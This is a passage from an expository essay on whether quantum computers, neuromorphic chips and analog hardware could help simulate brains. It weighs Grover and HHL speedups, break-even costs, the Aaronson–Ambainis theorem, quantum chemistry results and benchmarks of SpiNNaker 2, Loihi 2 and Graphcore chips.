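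The computer and scan required depend on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This layer would be a set of large-scale properties that hold everything relevant to memory and thought and behave like an ordinary digital computation. Microscopic quantum events could affect it only as random noise with known probabilities. A computer's bits are such a layer. If the brain has one too, a scanner could copy it and ignore the quantum states beneath.

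Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of copying. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability, and a brain model could include such probabilities. Aaronson therefore imagined "freebits", qubits whose behaviour no one could predict even probabilistically. Their unpredictability would have to go back to the unknown state of the early universe. A photon from a laser wouldn't qualify, because a predictor could measure the laser and calculate the photon's probabilities.

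Scientists could test some of the idea's requirements. A microscopic event would have to influence a decision within a reasonable time, which might be ten seconds but not a year. It would also have to affect the brain without leaving other traces that a predictor could measure. Aaronson said he remained sceptical of the idea, but he claimed that present science can't rule it out and that someone who believes perfect copying is impossible in principle will be driven to accept something like it.

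One objection is that brains are unpredictable for many practical reasons, so quantum mechanics need not be invoked. Aaronson replied that future technology might overcome any practical obstacle, but a law of physics would limit even the best scanner.

Even if freebits exist, they would limit only attempts to copy or predict a particular person. Aaronson distinguished this from building a brain-like system that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a questioner that it is human. Alan Turing's own views seem to fit this distinction. In 1950, he argued that the difference between a digital machine and a continuous one would not help a questioner tell them apart. A year later, he mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum uncertainty might make a real brain impossible to predict. These views are compatible because a machine can talk as a person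 might without being able to predict what any particular person will say next.

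## What quantum computers could speed up in neuron models and machine learning

If the brain is not a quantum computer, a model of it consists of ordinary equations for voltages and chemicals, or of simpler rules for spikes. A quantum computer would still be useful if it solved those equations faster. But every known quantum speedup requires certain conditions, and spiking neurons do not meet most of them.

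### Searching for the right settings

Grover's algorithm finds a marked item in a long unsorted list of N items in about 0.8 × √N steps. It starts with the same amplitude for every item. Each step flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. In a list of four, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the marked one to −1/2 lowers the average to 1/4. Reflection turns an amplitude a into 2 × 1/4 − a, so the three unmarked amplitudes fall to 0 and the marked one rises to 1. After this single step, a measurement gives the marked item with certainty.

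A modeller could use Grover's algorithm to fit a neuron model to recordings. If the model has 28 unknown settings, such as the densities of its ion channels, and each could take ten values, there are 10²⁸ combinations. A blind search on an ordinary computer might have to check all of them, while Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹⁴ checks.

The quantum computer would have to do all the checking itself. *Quantum Computing at the Frontiers of Biological Sciences* (Emani, Warrell and colleagues, 2019) explains that handing a check to an ordinary computer would leak information about which item the search was testing, which would destroy the superposition. Each check would therefore require simulating the neuron on qubits. Modellers also usually use the errors from one attempt to choose the next, so Grover's algorithm has to compete with methods that need far fewer than 10²⁸ attempts.

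### Solving equations

Quantum solvers for linear equations could give a larger, exponential speedup. The best known is HHL, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd. It stores a list of N numbers as the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so a million numbers take 20 qubits. Given equations Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients, it produces a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of the solution x. The number of steps grows with log N instead of N.

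For this to work, most entries of A must be zero, and the computer must work out the others quickly. The numbers in b must be quick to load. The user must want only a summary of x, since reading out all of it would take at least N steps. A must also have a small condition number, which measures how much the equations can magnify small errors in b, because the running time grows roughly in proportion to that number. Emani and colleagues, who included Harrow, noted that such solvers handle large systems very well, but not large condition numbers or nonlinearity.

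The voltages along a neuron's branches obey linear equations as long as its ion channels stay fixed. But ordinary programs already solve these equations in time proportional to the number of compartments, and a detailed model has only hundreds or thousands of compartments per neuron, so an exponential speedup would save little time.

A related algorithm simulates huge numbers of masses joined by springs. The network conserves energy, and quantum operations keep the sum of squared amplitudes constant, so a programmer can encode the masses' positions and velocities as amplitudes whose squares add up to the total energy. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) suggest that new algorithms for certain differential equations could help simulate molecular mechanics, the structural health of buildings and waves in solids. A neuron doesn't conserve energy in this way, because its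 membrane constantly leaks charge and its pumps use energy to restore it.

Neurons are also nonlinear, which means that doubling the input can do much more than double the response. Programmers can sometimes replace a nonlinear equation with a longer list of linear ones. Take a quantity x that decays at a rate a but also feeds its own growth:

dx/dt = −ax + bx²

Treat x, x² and x³ as separate quantities y₁, y₂ and y₃. The rules of calculus then give

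dy₁/dt = −ay₁ + by₂

dy₂/dt = −2ay₂ + 2by₃

and so on. Each equation is linear, but the list never ends, so the programmer has to drop every power above some cut-off. This is safe only if the higher powers matter less and less. In this example, that requires bx₀/a to be less than 1, where x₀ is the starting value. In other words, the damping has to outweigh the nonlinearity.

The same equation is also a standard simplified model of a neuron, the quadratic integrate-and-fire model, with x as the voltage above rest. A voltage that starts below a/b decays to rest, while one that starts above a/b shoots upward, which represents a spike. So a/b is the neuron's threshold, and the linear equations are reliable only for inputs too weak to make the neuron fire.

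### Loading a brain and reading it out

A model of a particular brain has to include about 10¹⁵ synaptic strengths. Fifty qubits have enough amplitudes to hold them all, but a person's synapses follow no simple formula, so the computer would have to load them one by one. At 10,000 steps per second, loading them would take about 3,000 years.

A quantum random access memory (QRAM) might avoid some of this work. It would hold ordinary data and let a quantum computer look up many addresses in superposition. In 2019, Emani and colleagues knew of no design for a large, error-corrected QRAM and thought building one might be no easier than building a large quantum computer.

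Reading out the result is just as difficult, because measuring n qubits gives only n bits. Thirty-seven qubits have enough amplitudes to store one number for each neuron in a human brain, but measuring them gives 37 bits, about enough to identify one neuron. Finding out which of 86 billion neurons fired in a given millisecond would take billions of runs, and the computer would have to prepare the state again each time.

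Another obstacle is that a neuron's next spike depends on the spikes before it, so a simulator generally has to work through them in order. Quantum computers can't always shorten such a sequence of steps. Emani and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether a list of N bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Any single bit can change the answer, and both classical and quantum computers need a number of steps proportional to N.

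### Three proposals for quantum neurons and networks

Silva (2024), in *Leveraging Quantum Superposition to Infer the Dynamic Behavior*, avoided the readout problem by asking whether a network of model neurons can stay active after a given moment, a question with a short answer. The network can't stay active if every neuron has fallen silent, or if all of them are firing at once, as in an epileptic seizure.

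Silva's method stores each neuron's summed input as a 7-bit number, which allows 128 values. Grover's algorithm marks the values that occur in the network. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm then tests whether they all fall on the same side of the firing threshold. Deutsch–Jozsa has to cover all 128 values, so Silva runs it twice, setting the unused values to 0 the first time and to 1 the second.

For a million neurons with 100 distinct values, Silva counted 7 million steps on an ordinary computer and 1,131 on a quantum one, a speedup of about 6,000 times. The comparison is uneven because the quantum count leaves out the work of loading a million values. An ordinary computer that also started from the 100 distinct values would need only 100 seven-bit comparisons, or 700 steps. It could often stop sooner, because finding one firing neuron and one silent neuron would settle the question.

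The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm also guarantees a correct answer in one run only if the outputs are either all the same or split evenly between 0 and 1. Silva tried the method on six neurons, with values set by hand. When three were firing and three were silent, 488 of the 512 readings in the first pass were the same, compared with all 512 when every neuron was silent. It therefore takes repeated runs to tell a few differing outputs from none. Silva described large-scale simulation of neural activity as a separate use for quantum computers and did not attempt it.

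*Quantum Neuron* (Cao, Guerreschi and Aspuru-Guzik, 2017) addresses a more basic difficulty, which is that quantum operations are linear and a neuron's threshold is not. Its circuit uses a neuron's weighted inputs to set an angle θ for a helper qubit, then measures that qubit. With one result, the output qubit turns by arctan(tan² θ), which is closer to 0 than θ if θ is below 45 degrees, and closer to 90 degrees if θ is above 45. With the other result, the circuit undoes the change and tries again. Applying the procedure several times pushes the output towards a clear 0 or 1, like a neuron that either stays silent or fires.

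The team used these quantum neurons to build a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In a simulated test, a grid of nine qubits recovered the letter C after its top row was scrambled. An ordinary computer needs about n × t steps to make t updates to a network of n neurons. The quantum version needs about n²·⁰⁷⁵ × t, and more for high precision. For a thousand neurons, the quantum version therefore takes about 1,700 times as many steps.

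The quantum network can process many inputs in superposition, which an ordinary one cannot. In simulations, Cao and colleagues trained a network on a superposition of every example of a small logic task, and it then handled each example almost perfectly. But keeping the superposition takes a lot of memory. Updating a neuron would normally overwrite its old state, but quantum operations cannot erase information, so each update needs a new qubit while the old one keeps the previous state. Simulating one second of brain activity by updating each of 86 billion neurons a thousand times would use 86 trillion qubits. The computer could instead measure each neuron after updating it and reuse the qubits, but it would then be doing an ordinary calculation slowly.

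*Quantized Three-Ion-Channel Neuron Model for Neural Action Potentials* (Gonzalez-Raya, Solano and Sanz, 2019) turns the Hodgkin-Huxley model into a quantum circuit. The original model describes a patch of nerve membrane as an electrical circuit in which the membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and the sodium and potassium channels act like memristors, which are resistors whose resistance depends on past voltages. The quantum version replaces the memristors with quantum memristors and treats the circuit's voltage as a quantum variable. Its equations still produce a spike, along with voltage fluctuations that the original model lacks.

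Those fluctuations are a property of the proposed circuit, which engineers might build from superconducting or optical parts. They don't reveal anything new about nerve cells, whose spikes the ordinary equations already reproduce well. The team wanted a building block for brain-inspired quantum computers. Such a computer would be a new device that uses a neuron's equations, not a more faithful simulation of a brain.

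### When a quadratic speedup pays

A quantum computer may need fewer steps, but each step takes far longer. Suppose an ordinary computer performs C steps per second and a quantum computer performs Q. If a task takes N ordinary steps or √N quantum ones, the quantum computer finishes first when

√N / Q < N / C

which means that N has to be greater than (C / Q)². At the break-even point, both machines take C / Q² seconds. With 10¹⁸ ordinary steps and 10⁴ quantum steps per second, that point is at 10²⁸ steps, and both machines need about 300 years to reach it.

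The result depends heavily on the speeds assumed for the two machines. *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (2023) compared a 5-gigahertz ordinary processor with a 2-megahertz quantum one, and assumed that error correction would slow the quantum one a hundredfold, to 20,000 steps per second. Superconducting chips can now run about a million rounds of error correction per second, but one reliable operation usually takes several rounds, so a million steps per second is an optimistic figure for a machine built from them.

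| Ordinary computer | Ordinary steps per second | Quantum steps per second | Break-even task, in ordinary steps | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 10²⁸ | 300 years |
| Large supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 80 years |
| LineShine, at the speed it sustained in its brain-sized simulation | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Large supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 10²⁴ | 12 days |
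| One 5-gigahertz processor | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 12 seconds |

The last two rows look promising only because the table treats an ordinary step and a quantum step as equal amounts of work. Multiplying two numbers takes thousands of quantum operations. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) accounted for this and compared a future quantum computer with a single ordinary chip. With a quadratic speedup and just one floating-point operation per check, the quantum computer would break even only after several months. For it to be faster, each check could use at most 68 single-bit operations. Simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for one millisecond takes about 1,200 floating-point operations.

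The time to break even also grows in proportion to the length of each check. In the search for 28 neuron settings, checking one combination might mean simulating a second of activity, which takes 1.2 million operations. Even if each quantum operation did as much work as an ordinary one, the 300 years in the first row would become almost 400 million years.

Dividing a search among many machines speeds it up less for quantum computers than for ordinary ones. A hundred ordinary computers can split a list of N items and search it a hundred times faster than one could. A hundred quantum computers splitting the same list would each need √(N/100) steps, so they would finish only ten times faster than one quantum computer.

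Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They found that quadratic speedups would bring no advantage on early error-corrected machines without a significant improvement in error correction, even if reliable operations were more than ten times faster. Quartic speedups, which reduce N steps to the fourth root of N, looked much more practical. At the speeds in the table's first row, a quartic speedup would break even in about five seconds.

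### Speedups without structure

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, contrast Grover's search with the core of Shor's factoring algorithm to show why a problem's structure matters for quantum speedups. Mathematicians proved in 1997 that no quantum search of an unordered list, which has no pattern to use, can beat Grover's quadratic speedup. Shor's algorithm finds the period of a list that is guaranteed to repeat. Only a tiny fraction of all possible lists repeat, and that guarantee makes an exponential speedup possible.

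A team including Robin Kothari of Microsoft and Scott Aaronson found that the largest possible speedup for problems with no such guarantee is quartic (Microsoft, 2020). This limit applies to queries, the number of times an algorithm looks up a piece of its data.

The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, which an AI system proved in November 2026, extends this kind of limit to algorithms that need to work only on most inputs. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T queries to a string of bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change in that probability when the bit flips. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that if such a polynomial has degree at most d and variance at least v, some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷. The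 best earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It looks up the most influential bit, fixes its value in the polynomial and repeats until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer. It needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries to get within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

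That bound is far too large to be practical. With ten quantum queries and both tolerances at 10%, it is about 7 × 10³⁴. It matters because it grows more slowly than an exponential would. Doubling the number of quantum queries always multiplies the bound by 256, whereas with an exponential gap that factor would itself keep growing. The theorem still allows smaller speedups that could matter.

The theorem also has limits that could leave room for a quantum advantage. It covers only yes-or-no questions, and Blanc and colleagues point out that the equivalent claim is false for search problems, where the answer can be a long string. In 2024, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry published a search problem on random data for which ordinary computers need exponentially more queries than quantum computers. The theorem also covers only the number of queries, not the time a computer spends processing the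 results.

The theorem does apply when each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability, as in an idealised recording of neurons that fire randomly and independently. Real brain recordings and the text used to train AI systems are full of patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large speedup on them. But nobody has found a pattern in either that quantum interference can exploit the way Shor's algorithm exploits a period.

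### Training AI on a quantum computer

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI and quantum computing will have merged by the time AI is a hundred years old. Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist who co-founded a quantum-networking company, and Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum AI laboratory. Their boldest argument concerns the cost of training. Developers usually make the number of training examples roughly proportional to the number of weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. With n of each, one pass through the data takes about n² steps, and t passes take t × n². A proposed quantum algorithm for certain wide, deep networks would take about

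n + t × log n

steps, where the first term is the cost of loading the data. For a trillion examples and ten passes, the ordinary method takes 10²⁵ steps and the quantum one about 10¹².

The saving depends on a QRAM, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows how to build one that is both fast and protected from errors at a reasonable cost. Loading the data could also take longer than ordinary training. Loading a trillion examples one at a time, at 10,000 operations per second, would take three years. An ordinary machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish all ten training passes in four months. The quantum method would be faster only if loading were much faster or if developers used the loaded data to train many networks.

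Other proposed uses of quantum computers in machine learning don't need a QRAM. Spiropulu and Neven describe an algorithm that encodes a long stream of ordinary data as small rotations of a quantum state. It can then classify or simplify the data with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer. When the data come from a quantum experiment and stay in quantum form, a quantum computer can sometimes learn from exponentially fewer examples, as experiments on small, noisy machines have shown. A quantum computer could also produce training data for ordinary AI, such as accurate energies for molecules whose electrons interact strongly. This use is the easiest to defend because it applies quantum computers to quantum physics and leaves the learning to ordinary chips.

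Many other proposals involve training a quantum circuit by adjusting its gates, much as developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights. The computer measures the slope of the error with respect to each setting, then moves the setting in the direction that reduces the error. In a large circuit with random starting settings, the slope is usually almost zero for every setting, a problem known as a barren plateau. For n qubits, a typical slope may be about 1/2ⁿᐟ², and measuring a slope of size s takes about 1/s² runs. A 50-qubit circuit could therefore need about 10¹⁵ runs to find which way to move a single setting. Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, but ordinary computers can simulate many of the restricted circuits.

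Better ordinary algorithms have also eliminated some of the claimed quantum speedups. In 2016, two researchers proposed a quantum algorithm that recommends products from a table of customers' past choices and seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. It relied on storing the table in a form that made quantum states easy to prepare. In 2018, Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, showed that the same form of storage lets an ordinary computer sample the most important entries, and that a modest sample is enough for good recommendations. This removed the exponential advantage, and similar methods later removed it from several other quantum learning algorithms.

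Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that no one has shown much in practice. Their table of quantum learning methods lists caveats including slow loading, long running times and no demonstrated advantage on real data. Their best argument is that researchers found by experiment that ordinary neural networks work well, and still can't fully explain why, so quantum methods may also do better than theory predicts once the machines are large enough for a fair test. That is a good reason to keep experimenting, but not a reason to think that AI on ordinary chips will stall in the meantime.

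### Demonstrations and rematches

Claims of quantum advantage have a mixed record. In 2019, Google reported that its Sycamore chip had taken under four minutes to do a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. By 2024, a laboratory in Shanghai had done the same calculation in 14 seconds on ordinary hardware, according to Chip.pl's *Nastała bezwarunkowa supremacja kwantowa. Teksańscy badacze zakończyli wieloletni spór* (2025).

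Some newer demonstrations come with proofs that no better ordinary algorithm can erase the quantum advantage. A team at the University of Texas at Austin used 12 qubits for a task that provably requires at least 62 bits of ordinary memory, and the best known ordinary method uses 382. Daniel Lidar's group ran a version of Simon's problem on 127-qubit IBM chips and showed an exponential speedup that depends on no unproven assumption, SciTechDaily reported. In Simon's problem, each output of a function comes from exactly two inputs, and the solver has to find the hidden string of bits that links each pair. Both tasks are artificial. A phone has billions of bits of memory, far more than the 382 needed for the first task, and very little data outside mathematics has the structure of Simon's problem.

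A quantum algorithm that takes fewer steps or uses less memory may still not save any time. *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (2025) re-examined several claims of quantum advantage by measuring total runtime, including preparation and readout. None of the quantum machines showed a practical advantage over well-chosen ordinary methods. In one case, the quantum algorithm needed exponentially fewer queries, but a well-tuned GPU still finished sooner at every problem size the experimenters could reach.

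Google's Willow chip has the best claim to a useful result. It calculated how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, and Spiropulu and Neven report that it outperformed ordinary supercomputers. The calculation can help chemists work out a molecule's shape from magnetic resonance data. Google's team and researchers at Berkeley have tried this on small organic molecules and hope to extend it to proteins. This is again a simulation of quantum physics, so it doesn't suggest that the chip would simulate spikes well.

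### Quantum computers in late 2026 and the chemistry they do

Work published in November 2026 still used Helios, which Quantinuum had launched a year earlier. Helios has 98 qubits, each a single charged atom, and makes about eight errors in every 10,000 two-qubit operations. At that rate, a calculation with 1,000 such operations has a 45% chance of running without an error. With 10,000 operations, still far short of Preskill's billions, the chance falls to about one in 3,000. Error correction can make longer calculations possible, but it uses up qubits. A Harvard group has demonstrated a system with 3,000 qubits, although keeping that many in place is easier than computing with all of them.

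Chemists therefore give quantum computers small pieces of large problems. Peter Coveney of University College London and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a simulation of 1,173,254 atoms, which Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes. They studied a human receptor protein that cuts its own backbone in two early in its life. Coveney stressed that the quantum computer did not simulate a million atoms. The team divided the problem into three layers:

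- Graphics chips simulated the whole system, most of it water and the fatty membrane around the protein, as balls on springs that obey Newton's laws.
- Ordinary computers treated 175 atoms around the cut with density functional theory, a standard approximation for the behaviour of electrons.
- The quantum computer handled 26 electrons in 26 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. Each orbital has room for two electrons with opposite spins, so the problem took 52 qubits.

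The 13 electrons of each spin can fill 26 orbitals in about 10 million ways, so the two spins together have roughly 100 trillion possible arrangements. The quantum computer sampled these and picked out the ones likely to matter. Ordinary computers then calculated the energy. Highfield reports that the quantum processor had no obvious advantage on this problem. For Coveney, it is an open question whether larger and more reliable machines will find important arrangements that ordinary computers miss.

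Other work split the computation between quantum and ordinary computers in a similar way. *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (2026) studied proteins with smaller molecules attached. *Molecular energies from sparse quantum prolate diagonalization on a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2026) used Helios to calculate the energy of a molecule in water. It represented each nearby water molecule by a few fixed electric charges that shift the energies of the electrons in the molecule being studied. The team also ran the method on an ordinary computer simulating a quantum one, so the problem was still small enough for ordinary hardware.

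Larger quantum computers may not change this division much. The 2026 review *Scientific applications of quantum computing* concludes that whole biological processes are not a realistic target for quantum simulation. It predicts that quantum computers will handle small regions where electrons interact strongly, such as the site where an enzyme breaks a bond, and may also speed up the calculation of electrical forces between distant atoms.

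One of the review's examples is the splitting of ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps in a neuron's membrane. A quantum computer might calculate a more accurate value than present methods for the energy needed to break the bond, which would give modellers a better reaction rate to use on an ordinary computer.

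## Brain-like, analog and other unconventional chips

Most of the exotic machines other than quantum computers that people propose for simulating brains are meant to close the gap in energy use between brains and conventional chips. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. The ten graphics chips that would supply Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draw 300 watts each, or 3,000 watts in all.

### Where an ordinary chip's energy goes

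An ordinary computer stores numbers in memory and moves them to a processor for calculations. Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. By a widely used estimate from the engineer Mark Horowitz, fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

Graphics chips can spread the energy used to fetch a number over many calculations. For example, an AI program can load one weight and apply it to a whole batch of inputs. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found that larger batches cut a small graphics chip's energy use per input by a factor of up to 20, although each answer took longer.

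A brain model offers fewer chances to do this because each spike goes to thousands of synapses scattered across memory, and each synapse may need only one addition. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that processors running such models spend most of their time waiting for data. In a brain, a synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched.

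### The heat cost of erasing a bit

Better engineering can reduce these losses, but physics sets a minimum cost for one kind of operation. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least

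E = kT ln 2

This minimum is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits could therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Carlsmith used this to set an upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain. An ordinary operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A computer running on the brain's power could do at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. Existing designs for digital multipliers erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹. Carlsmith took the most generous case, one operation per erased bit, and thought it very unlikely that matching a brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

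The argument isn't conclusive, because the limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. A machine that adds 3 and 4 and keeps the 3 along with the answer has erased nothing, because it can still work out the 4. In principle, a computer can run any calculation this way with a modest amount of extra time and memory. The ceiling holds only if the brain erases about one bit for each useful step and one floating-point operation can replace that step.

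Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought both conditions were likely. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that dodging a rock means reducing the information in trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, which discards nearly all of it. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its main fuel, to do as much computing as one floating-point operation. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a second, which would put the ceiling at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s without relying on Landauer's principle.

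Others were more cautious. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some brain processes might come close to doing the same. The physicist David Wolpert thought a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

The ceiling also applies only to matching a brain's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the brain's metabolites is more than a thousand times higher.

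Posts on LessWrong disagree about how close the brain comes to physical limits. If it were close, chip designers could never do much better. *Brain Efficiency* argues that it is, partly because a synapse acts as an analog multiplier, which needs far more energy than a simple switch. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this analysis. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) cites an energy use of 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for each spike that reaches a synapse, which is 6 million to 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Some of this energy goes to carrying the signal and to more than one bit of precision, so the real margin is smaller, but the figures suggest it is still large.

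### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory beside the circuits that use it and by doing most of their work only when a spike arrives. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the chips' efficiency to most neurons being silent at any moment.

The SpiNNaker 2 chip, designed by engineers in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors, each with its own memory. The neuron models are ordinary software, so users can change them freely. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 simple neurons and draws less than a quarter of a watt when idle.

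Their measurements against an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, show where this design helps. On a small neural-network layer with a single input, SpiNNaker 2 used about a twentieth of the energy but took nine times as long. On a large matrix multiplication, it used four times as much energy as the GPU and took about 700 times as long, mostly because it had to fetch data from external memory. It did best with a language model designed to send signals only when something changes, using an eighteenth of the GPU's energy but taking eight times as long.

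The largest SpiNNaker 2 machine, in Dresden, has about 35,000 chips and 5 million processors in eight racks. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it has room for about 5 billion neurons, or 6% of a human brain's. In mid-2026, its builders were still developing the software to use the whole machine.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses, which fit more neurons into each chip but support fewer kinds of program. Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel's comparison of Hala Point with an owl's brain, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*, is based only on the number of neurons. Hala Point has room for about 110 synapses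 per neuron, while a neuron in the cortex typically has several thousand. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses, a low estimate for a human brain, would take about 800 Hala Points and up to 2 megawatts.

Researchers have also run models of real nervous systems on Loihi 2. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) used the wiring of the fruit fly brain. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared roundworm models on the chip with the same models run in NEURON, a standard simulator for ordinary computers. The chip used several orders of magnitude less energy, mainly because it finished much sooner. Storing and routing connections may limit larger models more than the number of neurons does, according to the study.

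China's largest neuromorphic machine, called Darwin Monkey or Wukong, has the same imbalance. Zhejiang University, which built it, says it has 15 servers with 64 Darwin-3 chips each and typically draws 2,000 watts. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives its capacity as more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, or about 50 synapses per neuron. Its neuron count approaches a macaque's, but that doesn't make it a working model of a macaque's brain.

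The related *DarwinWafer* (2025) reports simulations of a zebrafish brain with 70,000 neurons and a mouse brain with 9.5 million. The mouse model had only about 53 synapses per neuron and matched the biological data less closely than the zebrafish model.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, goes further and gives each neuron its own analog circuit. The circuit's voltage follows the same kind of equation as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so the machine doesn't need to calculate the equation step by step. The circuits run 10,000 times faster than living neurons, so three simulated hours take about a second. The drawback is that the hardware is rigid. Each neuron circuit in the second version has 256 synapses, and a chip has 131,072, so a model of one square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips.

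The equipment around a neuromorphic chip can also cancel its savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single SpiNNaker 2 chip ran each step of a small network in 5 to 12 microseconds, while an ordinary processor and a GPU took 1 to 2.5 milliseconds. But the SpiNNaker 2 system used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the other two for interfacing with the hardware.

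### One network on many machines

Claims about neuromorphic chips are hard to compare because builders usually choose their own tests. A fairer comparison uses a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 simple spiking neurons and 300 million synapses. Teams have run the full model on many machines, and their results must match the same reference spike statistics. Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023, and Schöfmann and colleagues added a new record in October 2026.

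| Machine | Year | Speed compared with living tissue | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary servers | 2018 | 0.4 times | 9,941 |
| SpiNNaker 1, neuromorphic | 2019 | 1 times | 601 |
| 2 ordinary servers | 2022 | 1.9 times | 480 |
| 1 Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 3.7 times | 74 |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 times | 48 |
| 4 Graphcore AI chips | 2026 | 22.7 times | 13 |

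The GPU was almost four times faster than SpiNNaker 1 and used an eighth of the energy, but it was made with 5-nanometre technology, while SpiNNaker 1 was made with 130-nanometre technology. Senk and colleagues found that SpiNNaker 1 could compete with ordinary chips whose features were about a tenth the size, so its design does help. They expected SpiNNaker 2 to be about ten times more efficient. That would bring it to about 60 nanojoules, close to the GPU, but this is only a forecast.

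The record-holder is an ordinary digital chip that Graphcore designed for AI. It does well because each of its many processors has its own fast memory. Using eight chips instead of four slowed the simulation to at most 15.6 times real time, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. Graphcore's energy figure covers only the chips, while neuroAIx's includes memory and other parts on the circuit boards, so the true gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

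BrainScaleS has run only a scaled-down version of the model, using about 12 nanojoules per event. All these machines are still far less energy-efficient than a brain. The Graphcore chips use 13 nanojoules per event, which is between 17,000 and 700,000 times as much as a brain uses.

### Computing with currents and light

Analog in-memory chips avoid fetching numbers by calculating inside the memory. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. A voltage V across the cell produces a current G × V, and currents that flow into a shared wire add up:

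I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

This weighted sum is the main operation in both artificial neural networks and simple neuron models, and the wire computes it in one step. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an analog circuit can multiply two 8-bit values with 4 to 8 transistors, compared with about 3,000 for a digital circuit.

In 2023, IBM described an analog chip for speech recognition that had 35 million memory cells and sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. SpiNNaker 2 reaches 2.8 trillion with 8-bit arithmetic when all its data fit on the chip. Analog computing loses precision because the cells are noisy and their conductances drift. The chip must also convert signals between analog and digital form, which uses up part of the energy saving. A human brain has at least 3 million times as many synapses as the IBM chip had cells.

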